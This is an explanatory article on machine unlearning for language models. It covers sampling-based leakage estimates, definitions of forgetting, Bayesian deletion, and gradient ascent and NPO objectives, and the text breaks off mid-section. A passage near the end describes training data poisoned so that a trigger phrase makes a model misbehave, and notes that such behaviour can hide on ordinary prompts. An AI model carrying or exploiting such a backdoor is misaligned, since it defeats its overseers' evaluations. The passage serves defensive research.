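# Unlearning and alignment as probabilistic problems for large language models

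## Language models as probability distributions over text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. A chatbot usually draws its reply at random according to those probabilities, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. Developers sometimes need a trained model to stop producing certain text. Unlearning methods aim to remove particular data or knowledge from a model, and refusal training makes a model decline certain requests. Both change the model's probabilities, so judging whether either has worked means considering the whole distribution of possible replies. A single harmless reply is weak evidence that harmful ones are unlikely.

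People want information removed from language models for several reasons. Some can invoke privacy law, such as the European Union's right to be forgotten. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers the case of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their work, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). Models may also contain knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for removing this knowledge in addition to having models refuse requests for it, so that an attacker who got past the refusals would find nothing useful.

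### From one token to a whole reply

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. At each step the network computes a score u, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so every token gets some probability. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes the distribution's tail of implausible tokens to this property. Unless unlikely tokens are cut off, no reply has a probability of exactly zero, so the practical question for unlearning is how small the probability of an unwanted reply has become.

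The probability of a whole reply follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and a reply of m tokens, y₁ to yₘ, one multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

P(y₁ … yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

The output distribution for that prompt is the full set of these products, one for each possible reply. It is too large to write down. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that the number of possible replies soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about 10^94 replies of twenty tokens. Someone with access to the token probabilities can compute the probability of one particular sentence exactly, but the total for all the sentences that would reveal a fact is impractical to compute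 because a fact can be worded in countless ways. In practice, evaluators sample replies and count how many reveal the fact.

### Decoding settings

A decoding method turns the probabilities into a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which gives one reply per prompt. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so replies to the same prompt can vary.

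Two settings adjust sampling. Temperature, t, divides every logit before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it; as t approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales those that remain.

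Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to avoid two kinds of bad prose. In their experiments with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, methods that search for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, while sampling from the unaltered distribution produced text that drifted into incoherence. They attributed the incoherence to tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability is high enough that sampling picks them too often.

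Deployed systems commonly sample their outputs. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report in *Leak@k* that unlearning benchmarks have instead relied almost entirely on greedy decoding, which they grant is convenient and reproducible. These benchmarks therefore test only one output per prompt from the model's distribution, while users see many.

### How a clean greedy reply can hide a leak

Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels, and someone asks who Harry's best friends are. Scholten and colleagues use this question in their conference slides, where greedy decoding gives "Frank and Sarah", a wrong answer that reveals nothing from the novels, but sampling can produce the correct answer, "Ron and Hermione". The probabilities below are invented, and the word "and" has probability 1 to keep the arithmetic short.

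| First name | Probability | Likeliest second name | Probability given the first | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.50 | Sarah | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| Sarah | 0.46 | Peter | 0.90 | 0.414 |
| Ron | 0.04 | Hermione | 0.75 | 0.030 |

Greedy decoding always picks "Frank" first, because 0.50 is the largest probability in the first step, and then "Sarah". The most probable reply is "Sarah and Peter", but greedy decoding can't produce it after choosing "Frank" as the first word. The unwanted reply has a probability of 3%, but a tester who uses greedy decoding will never see it, however often they repeat the question.

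A tester who samples probably will. One sample misses the unwanted reply with probability 0.97, and k independent samples all miss it with probability 0.97^k. For any leakage probability p, meaning the chance that one sampled reply reveals what the developer meant to remove, the chance of at least one leak in k samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a probability p = 3% of revealing the answer, ten samples will reveal it at least once with probability 26%, and 23 samples raise that above one half. For a hundred samples, the probability is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. If p were 0.1%, a hundred samples would reveal the answer less than 10% of the time. A batch of samples without the answer is therefore much better evidence of unlearning than a greedy reply without it, but sampling can still miss the answer when p is small.

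Decoding settings change p. If the other 0.25 of the probability after "Ron and" belongs to a single name, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the probability of "Ron and Hermione" from 3% to about 0.3%, and the chance of seeing it in a hundred samples is only 27%. With top-p at 0.95, it never appears, because "Frank" and "Sarah" together hold 0.96 of the probability at the first step and "Ron" is excluded. A leakage probability therefore depends on both the model and its decoding settings, and a figure measured under one setting may be badly wrong under another.

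Something similar happens in real models. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested models after unlearning on a set of BBC news articles, and asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, one model produced a stock line about the BBC and external websites. Among 64 samples at a temperature of only 0.2, the most revealing reply contained 669. Two other unlearning methods showed the same pattern. Their explanation, which the table above illustrates, is that sampling occasionally picks a first sensitive token that greedy decoding always passes over. The distribution then becomes sharply peaked, so the rest of the secret is very likely to follow.

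A model retrained from scratch without those articles also produced 669 in one of its 64 samples. That may be a lucky guess, since a bus numbered 666 has few plausible replacement numbers. Either way, a correct answer in a large batch of samples does not prove that a model retains information from the training data, and a leakage rate is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the rate for a model retrained without that data.

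European regulators and courts have also had to address the probabilistic character of these models. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining that data from it, by extraction or through queries, is insignificant. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for this likelihood. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for musicians, over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court did not accept OpenAI's objection that the system only strings together the most likely words and does not always give the same answer. The judgment was not yet final when she wrote. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds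 that it made no difference to the court that the model stores the works as probability values rather than as a plain copy.

### Forget sets, retain sets and benchmarks

An unlearning experiment needs a forget set and a retain set. The forget set is the data, or the set of questions, whose effect the developer wants to remove. The retain set covers what the model should handle as before. The two sets can be closely related. For example, one experiment uses the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and a fan wiki about them as its retain set.

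That experiment belongs to one of three benchmarks on which much of the published evidence rests:

- TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, so that no model can have met them in its earlier training.
- MUSE, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books.
- WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

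Unlike the other benchmarks, WMDP uses questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and does not identify the training documents that knowledge came from. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) therefore object in *Position* that it does not test the deletion of any well-defined body of data. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions in WMDP, but the subsets listed in *ICCU* (2026) add up to 3,668.

### Judges and KL divergence

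To count leaks, an evaluator needs a judge, which is a function, classifier or model that scores each reply. Scholten and colleagues write it as a function h that scores a reply 0 if it leaks nothing and 1 if it leaks everything. The simplest judge looks for a keyword. ROUGE-L, which many unlearning papers use, measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with the reference answer. Other judges check whether a reader would infer the true answer from the reply, or use a second language model to score it.

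The choice of judge affects the measured leakage probability. In the Harry Potter example, the probability is 3% if a reply must contain both names to count as a leak, but 4% if "Ron" alone is enough. ROUGE-L has a different weakness, because it can give a high score to a reply that copies the phrasing of the reference answer but gets the one important fact wrong.

A judge scores single replies. To compare two whole distributions, researchers often use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

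KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all replies y. The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so a training objective that uses one direction can be almost unaffected by a difference that makes the other direction infinite. Suppose we sort replies into "leak" and "clean", and model A leaks 3% of the time while model B never does. KL(B‖A) is then log(1/0.97), or about 0.03, but KL(A‖B) is infinite because A sometimes leaks and B gives leaks zero probability.

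### Two ways of training a model further

After initial training on large amounts of text, a model usually goes through further stages that shape how it answers. The two stages described next both make some replies more probable and others less.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example replies that people or other models wrote. At each step it adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, to raise the probability of the next token in the example.

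In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model generates replies, which are then scored, often by a second model fitted to human preferences. Training shifts probability towards the replies that score well. Developers commonly add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its earlier version. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that these methods can otherwise change the model too much.

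### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes a language model less likely to produce unwanted output, but the knowledge behind that output may stay in the weights, in which case the model could produce it again. Removal eliminates the knowledge or the influence of the training data itself, so the model would have to relearn what was removed.

The top-p setting in the earlier example is pure suppression, because it reduced the leakage probability to exactly zero without changing any of the model's weights. Yoon and colleagues describe such controls, which act only while the model generates text, as external filters. Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most gradient-based unlearning methods, which adjust weights by further training, at the level of behavioural suppression. Xu and colleagues likewise hold that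 a change in the parameters does not by itself show that unlearning has succeeded.

Sampling many replies to a prompt can estimate the model's output distribution for that prompt, but it doesn't show what information the weights still hold. A model that has lost a fact and a model that assigns it a tiny probability can both produce samples that omit the fact on every test prompt. Telling them apart takes a different kind of experiment, such as retraining each model a little and measuring how fast the fact comes back.

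## What it means for a model to have forgotten

Researchers use "unlearning" for at least three goals: making a model behave as if it had never seen the forget set, making it unlikely to reveal certain information, and making it decline certain requests. Each goal amounts to a condition on probabilities, and a model can meet one while failing the others.

### Matching a retrained model

The classical definition compares unlearning with retraining. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. F cannot have influenced a model trained from scratch on D \ F, which is everything in D except F. This model is the retrained reference.

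Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the data usually vary from run to run. Two retrained models will therefore differ a little. The definition allows for this by comparing distributions over whole models, which are different from one model's output distribution over replies. In the form that Yoon and colleagues give, exact unlearning requires that

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D \ F)

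Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how much retrained models can differ. They taught invented facts to small open models from five families, and built each reference by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. When they rebuilt the references, the loss on a fact (the negative logarithm of its probability) changed by up to 0.93 at the 90th percentile, which is equivalent to multiplying or dividing the probability by about 2.5. A single retrained model is therefore only one sample of how a model should behave after forgetting.

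Exact equality is rarely attainable for large models, so most work allows some tolerance. The best-known version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much a published result can reveal about any one record. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in S) + δ

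The set S can stand for any property, such as giving the right answer to a particular question. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference, which matters mostly for rare events. When both are zero, the two distributions are equal, so *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) treats exact unlearning as the (0, 0) case. The paper describes a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that ranked methods by fixing δ at a small value and computing ε for each.

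The inequalities for models also hold for their replies, because sampling a reply is one more random step applied to the model. Suppose retrained models leak a fact in 3% of replies, averaged over training runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the unlearned model's average leakage probability must lie between about 2.6% and 3.4%. A method that reduces leakage to zero would fail this test, because retrained models sometimes guess the fact, and a model that never does is distinguishable from them.

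Similar replies to a few prompts do not imply similar models. Yoon and colleagues accept definitions that compare replies to a stated set of prompts under a stated decoding rule, but the result then depends on the prompts. Yang and Yeung scored unlearned models by their KL divergence from the reference on the phrasings used in training. When they reworded the questions, models that had looked adequate still had a loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 below the level for facts never learned, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability.

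What exact unlearning removes is narrower than all knowledge of the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain this with an existing measure of memorisation. For a training example x,

memorisation of x = P(correct on x after training with x) − P(correct on x after training without x)

If models answer correctly 90% of the time with x in the training data and 85% without it, only five percentage points are due to x. The other 85 come from generalisation, so a correctly unlearned model still answers correctly 85% of the time. A model trained under a strong differential privacy guarantee needs no change to forget one record, because no single record influenced it much. The guarantee weakens as more records are removed, and in its simplest form the bound grows from ε to kε for k records.

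Some definitions allow references other than retraining by the original procedure. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) requires only that the unlearned models resemble the results of some "certifying algorithm", and it treats the forget set as private and the remaining data as public.

### Limiting leaks and requiring refusals

An output-based goal drops the retrained reference. It sets a limit τ and requires, for every prompt x in some chosen set, that

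P(sampled reply leaks | x) ≤ τ

In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) define their problem as removing information from a model's outputs without retraining. They class this as empirical unlearning, separate from exact and approximate unlearning. They justify this goal by noting that it is hard to say what distribution a model should have after forgetting without access to a model that never saw the data, and such a model is usually too expensive to train.

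A policy goal specifies what the model should do instead. For prompts within its scope, the probability of declining should be close to one, and on other prompts the model should answer as before. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) argues that an unlearning target must state both the scope and the intended response, such as a refusal with an explanation. It attributes the gibberish and excessive forgetting produced by earlier methods to the lack of such a target.

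The table uses invented probabilities to apply the three goals to the bus route question from the BBC articles. The answer to the question is 669. The output limit is 1%, and the policy requires the model to decline at least 99% of the time.

| Model | Gives 669 | Gives another number | Declines | Matches retraining | Meets output limit | Meets policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 2% | 90% | 8% | Yes | No | No |
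| Model that always refuses | 0% | 0% | 100% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model that avoids only 669 | 0% | 92% | 8% | Not exactly | Yes | No |

The model that avoids only 669 would count as approximately unlearned on this prompt if δ were 0.02 or more. The retrained reference meets neither of the other goals, although it was never trained on the article.

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, treat this mismatch as a problem for law and policy. A model retrained without one person's records might still infer that person's health from data about similar people and details in the prompt. A method that only makes certain outputs less likely would probably not satisfy a law that required removal of the training data. They also point out that someone must decide what to remove before retraining. Deleting every copyrighted image of Spider-Man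 would still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything related to spiders, comics and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended.

### The Bayesian deletion formula

Bayesian statistics gives the retraining goal a compact form. A Bayesian model does not settle on one set of parameters θ. It gives every possible setting a probability, called the posterior, which combines a prior belief with the likelihood, the probability of the data under that setting. If F and the retained data are independent once θ is known, the likelihood of the full data is the product of the two likelihoods. Dividing by the forget set's share then undoes its effect:

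p(θ | D \ F) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(F | θ)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are only two settings, A and B, with posterior probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and that the forget set has probability 0.1 under A and 0.6 under B. Dividing each posterior probability by the corresponding probability of the forget set gives 2.5 for A and 1.25 for B, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. B was more probable only because it gave the forget set a higher probability, so A becomes more probable once that data is removed.

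The independence assumption holds when a model scores each document separately. It fails if a developer wants to delete one paragraph and keep the rest of the document, because a language model predicts later tokens from earlier ones. *Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone, 2026) gives a rule that does not need the assumption. The rule divides by p(F | θ, D \ F), the likelihood of the forget set given both the parameters and the retained data. The simpler formula is a special case. The paper also extends the rule to learning from a loss function instead of a likelihood. If deleting two pieces of data in turn must give the same result as deleting them together, the correct update multiplies the belief in each parameter setting by the exponential of the original learning rate times that setting's loss on the deleted data.

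The difficulty is that nobody has the exact posterior of a large neural network. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, studied what happens when a simpler distribution stands in for it. With the exact posterior, they show, one can find the retrained posterior by choosing the distribution q that minimises

E_q[log p(F | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the forget set, so reducing it makes the model worse at predicting that data. The KL term penalises movement away from the full posterior. Without it, reducing the first term could make the model useless, which the paper calls catastrophic unlearning.

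Catastrophic unlearning can return when the posterior is approximate. The approximation is least accurate at parameter settings to which it gives little probability. At some of these settings, the forget set also has a tiny likelihood, and dividing by it turns a small error into a large one. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues tried turning off unlearning wherever the approximate posterior falls below a threshold. They also tried minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction. On a synthetic classification task, the original method without a threshold misclassified the region of the erased points, while the reversed divergence worked well.

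Their largest test removed 100,000 records from a model of about two million flights. Before unlearning, the KL divergence from the retrained posterior was 4,344. The thresholded method reduced it to 1,943 at its best reported setting, and the reversed divergence to 367. These are substantial reductions, but the posteriors still differed. In their neural network experiment, they treated only 650 weights in the last layer as uncertain and held the rest fixed. Language models have billions of weights, so for them the formula is more useful as a statement of the goal than as a procedure.

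### When the forget set is not enough

Unlearning in an ordinary trained model is often impossible without going back to the retained data, even though the Bayesian formula uses only the full posterior and the forget set. For example, a learner that stores only the largest number in its training data will store 9 whether it was trained on {3, 9} or {5, 9}. After 9 is deleted, retraining would give 3 in the first case and 5 in the second, but a method that has only the stored 9 and the deletion request cannot determine which is right.

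*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves a theorem about this kind of collision. If several datasets lead to nearly the same trained model but to well-separated retrained models, a method that uses only the trained model and the forget set produces nearly the same result for all of them, so it cannot be close to every retrained model. Such methods therefore cannot in general combine a small ε with a useful model. The Bayesian formula avoids this problem because a full posterior still carries the influence of the retained data, whereas an ordinary trained model is a single setting of the parameters.

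The order of training matters too. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set. They proved that if two copies of a linear model are trained in two stages on the same datasets but in opposite orders, and each then takes repeated steps to raise its loss on the forget set, the copies diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of them can be close to the retrained reference.

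Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, and unlearned the dataset that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of unlearning reduced the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when that dataset had come first in training, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. They conclude that equivalence to retraining is an ill-posed target for these methods, and call for rethinking the definition of unlearning where a model's training history is hard to obtain. Their results do not cover methods that also use retained data, and a retrained model can remain a meaningful standard even if one family of methods cannot reach it.

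### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for exact or approximate equivalence to retraining without a precisely specified forget set. They sort the other work that goes by the name into five groups, which can overlap:

- Likelihood suppression lowers the probability of chosen replies.
- Representation obfuscation scrambles the model's internal activity or flattens its predictions, so that its answers on a topic become unreliable.
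- Knowledge editing replaces an answer with a different one.
- Behavioural refusal trains the model to say that it does not know or will not answer.
- Inference-time intervention changes prompts or filters outputs and leaves the weights alone.

None of these has the retrained model as its target. For example, a retrained model might answer confidently from other evidence, while an obfuscated model would answer almost at random. Yoon and colleagues argue that the shared name has distorted evaluation. TOFU comes with a retrained reference model, but several later papers left it out and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as success. A model that refuses every question scores very well on such a test. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) supports this criticism. It reports that unlearning methods can improve a model's benchmark scores while moving its output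 distribution further from that of a model trained only on the retained data.

Yoon and colleagues also answer five opposing views in their position paper. Two of these are arguments for the broader usage, one that policy-driven removal is a natural meaning of "making the model forget", and the other that in many products it is enough that users cannot obtain the information. Yoon and colleagues accept that both aims are worthwhile, but reply that the guarantees differ and that a policy's boundaries are a matter of choice. For example, a request to forget bomb-making might cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. They are right that the guarantees differ, but whether the weaker one is sufficient depends largely on who has access to the weights. A company that keeps its weights private may need only a low probability of leakage. If the weights are public, the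 knowledge left in the model matters much more, because anyone can retrain it.

Another objection is that retraining a frontier model is too expensive for the definition to be practical. Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal can be well defined and still hard to reach, and they suggest substitutes such as repeating only the fine-tuning stage or using the last checkpoint before the model saw the forget set. That is a fair defence of the definition, but a substitute is useful only if it resembles the fully retrained model, which is difficult to check without retraining. It is also unclear whether an outsider could verify such a claim.

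Critics' strongest objection is that a retrained model may not be what people want. A model retrained without the data may invent answers because it lacks evidence, or still give the unwanted answer because it learned it elsewhere. The reply is that machine unlearning promises neither accuracy nor silence, and that a developer who needs either has a policy goal. This reply is consistent, but it concedes a lot. Equivalence to retraining is the wrong target for much safety work, because someone worried about weapons cares little about which document taught the model to help build one.

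The last proposal is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers such as "data" or "behaviour". Yoon and colleagues can accept this if each qualifier has a stated guarantee and reference. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with labels like "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether they describe the method or the result. They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of specific examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept when the forget set contains only some examples of it. Their reference for unlearning is a model retrained without any examples of that behaviour.

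So two papers that both call for stricter terminology use the same word for different goals. Naming the reference model in each claim would clarify more than agreeing on terminology.

### Hard cases

The definitions disagree when the forget set overlaps with other data or has effects beyond its own text. The simplest case is a fact that also appears in the retained data. Under equivalence to retraining, the model should keep the fact, whereas an output-based goal aimed at that fact would require the model to stop producing it, whatever its source. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for this case, uses documents that contain both shared and unique facts. A method succeeds only if it removes the facts unique to the deleted document and preserves the shared ones. This standard is sensible for a publisher withdrawing a licence, but it may be useless to a person whose address appears on several websites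 unless the forget set includes them all.

Facts can also follow from other facts. Suppose a model should forget that Ann is Carl's grandmother, but it knows that Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carl's mother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) would count the fact as forgotten only if no set of logical rules can deduce it from what the model retains. Removing either of the two remaining facts would prevent the deduction, but the request doesn't specify which to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a target back to the premises that support it and removing selected ones.

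*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues against fixed rules because real inferences are often uncertain. It extracts related facts from the model and uses a second language model as an adversary to try to infer the target from them. All of this goes beyond equivalence to retraining, since a model retrained without the sentence about Ann and Carl would keep both premises and could still infer the answer. Removing a premise that the retained data supports is a policy decision, sometimes a reasonable one, but it makes the model less like the retrained reference.

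Skills are harder to trace than facts. Yoon and colleagues consider a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must later unlearn them. The model may have gained what they call a derived capability, an ability that comes from the forget set but extends beyond its examples. If the model only learned to refuse the original questions, it would pass an output test but keep the improved reasoning. Equivalence to retraining gives a clear answer in principle. If the model solves 70% of new problems and a retrained one would solve 60%, unlearning must remove the extra ten points. But without retraining, nobody knows the second figure. Triantafillou and colleagues add that very general abilities may draw on so many examples that there is no natural set to remove, and they exclude such abilities from their definition.

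Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tested whether standard metrics detect such wider effects. For each forget set, they generated differently worded text that a model could learn from the set. They then applied unlearning to three language models, with forget sets drawn from a fantasy novel, toxic comments and text about biological weapons. In 61.1% of scenarios, the metrics gave clearly different results for the original and derived texts, mostly indicating that the model had forgotten the derived text less. Success on the forget set is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten related knowledge. The study doesn't prove that the remaining knowledge came from the forget set, because it had no retrained models for comparison and the models could have learned similar material elsewhere.

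When training data has been poisoned, the developer wants unlearning to remove the behaviour derived from it, whereas the usual concern is that abilities will be lost. An attacker might add training examples that make a model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. If the developer finds every poisoned example, exact unlearning would remove this behaviour, because a model retrained without those examples would not have it. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour even when given every poisoned example.

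If the developer finds only some of the examples, the definition no longer helps, because a model retrained without them still learns from the rest and may still respond to the phrase. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments in which methods built to remove specific examples failed badly under these conditions, and argue that the task needs a method that generalises from the examples found to the whole behaviour. An output-based goal could describe the right result, but only if its set of prompts includes the trigger phrase, because a poisoned model can have a leakage probability of zero on ordinary prompts.

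## How unlearning objectives move probability between answers

A definition of forgetting specifies the distribution a model should end up with, but most training objectives only lower the probability of the text in the forget set. Softmax then determines which other replies become more likely.

TOFU includes an invented author, Takashi Nakamura, whose father was a mechanic. Suppose a model has learned this and, when asked the father's job, answers "mechanic" with probability 0.70, "teacher" with 0.15, "doctor" with 0.10 and "I don't know" with 0.05 (these probabilities are made up). The developer wants the model to stop answering "mechanic".

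### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. Gradient ascent raises the same loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used gradient ascent to make models forget chosen passages. They reported that larger models lost little or no general ability, and sometimes improved after a few iterations. Later experiments showed that the outcome depends heavily on when training stops.

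The gradient explains why. If each of the four answers has its own logit, one step of size η changes the logits by

−η(1 − p) for the answer being removed, where p is its current probability

+ηpᵢ for every other answer i

The push against "mechanic" starts at 0.30η, grows to 0.90η by the time the answer's probability has fallen to 0.10, and approaches η as the probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training update. Both updates are proportional to 1 − p, so ordinary training slows down as the model learns an answer, while gradient ascent speeds up as the answer becomes less likely. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a proof by Garg and colleagues that gradient ascent drives the logits in a transformer's layers towards infinity, while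 the weights and gradients grow without bound.

The same weights serve every prompt, so pushing them this far to unlearn one fact damages the model's answers to other prompts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the model came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicted when to stop.

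### Gradient difference

An obvious repair is to keep training on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference, often shortened to GradDiff, minimises

L_GradDiff = average over the forget set of log π(y|x) − λ × average over the retain set of log π(y|x)

where λ sets the weight of the retain term. The two terms are badly matched. The push against forgotten answers grows as they become unlikely, whereas the retain term has little effect until the model starts getting retained answers wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, note that the forget term tends to dominate the updates. The consequences can be severe. In tests on the Harry Potter part of MUSE by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, gradient difference cut the model's score on questions it should still answer from 67.0 to 0.1.

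Careful tuning would not remove a deeper problem, which is that the objective has the wrong target. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, work this out exactly for linear regression. Let R be the loss on the retained data and F the loss on the forget set. Retraining minimises R, but gradient difference minimises R − ρF for some positive ρ. With a single forgotten example, their formula reduces to

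error after unlearning = error of the retrained model / (1 − ρk/n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and k, the example's leverage, measures how distinctive it is relative to the retained data. If ρk/n is 0.5, the unlearned model's error is twice that of the retrained one. At 0.9 it is ten times as large, and at 1 the objective no longer has a minimum. Unlearning therefore pushes the model past the point that retraining would reach, and furthest past it for unusual examples. A related quantity, called cross-leverage, determines how much of this error spreads to retained answers.

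Stopping when the loss on the forget set matches that of a retrained model may not prevent the overshoot, because the average loss measures only how improbable the old answers have become, not what replaced them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with small networks that had to forget one class of handwritten digit. At the same forget loss, different gradient-based methods produced clearly different outputs, and all could be far from the retrained model's.

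### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, tackles the growing push directly. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on pairs of replies to the same prompt, where people preferred one reply, y_w, over another, y_l. For each pair, DPO minimises

−(1/β) log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

In this formula π_ref is the model before training, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Minimising the loss makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model. A developer could supply a refusal as the preferred reply. Zhang and colleagues reasoned instead that a forget set contains only replies to avoid, so they dropped the preferred reply altogether. With a change of constant, what remains is

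L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] ) = (2/β) log( 1 + [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^β )

averaged over the forget set. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π(y|x)^β / ( π(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β )

Training starts from the original model, so at first π equals π_ref and W is 1. As the reply becomes less likely, the numerator shrinks towards zero while π_ref^β in the denominator stays fixed, so W also shrinks towards zero. For "mechanic", with β = 1 and the step size left out, the pushes compare as follows.

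| Probability of "mechanic" | Push under gradient ascent | Weight W | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

How quickly the weight W fades depends on β. With β = 0.1, W would still be about 0.90 when the probability had dropped to 0.10, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for logistic regression on forget examples that overlap little, the model's parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. Because a logarithm grows without limit, NPO makes divergence very slow but does not rule it out.

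The improvement on TOFU was large. The benchmark's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. When the task was to forget 5% of the data, only versions of NPO scored above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term did so while keeping most of the model's general ability, and with tuned weights it also passed the threshold when forgetting 90%. These figures somewhat overstate NPO's success. The main comparison uses each method's best epoch, which a developer could identify only with a retrained model, and finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none.

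The retain term protected utility, but raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved forget quality, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the usual sentence patterns while the NPO term removes the facts, so the model produces fluent but wrong answers, much as a retrained model would.

### Where the removed probability goes

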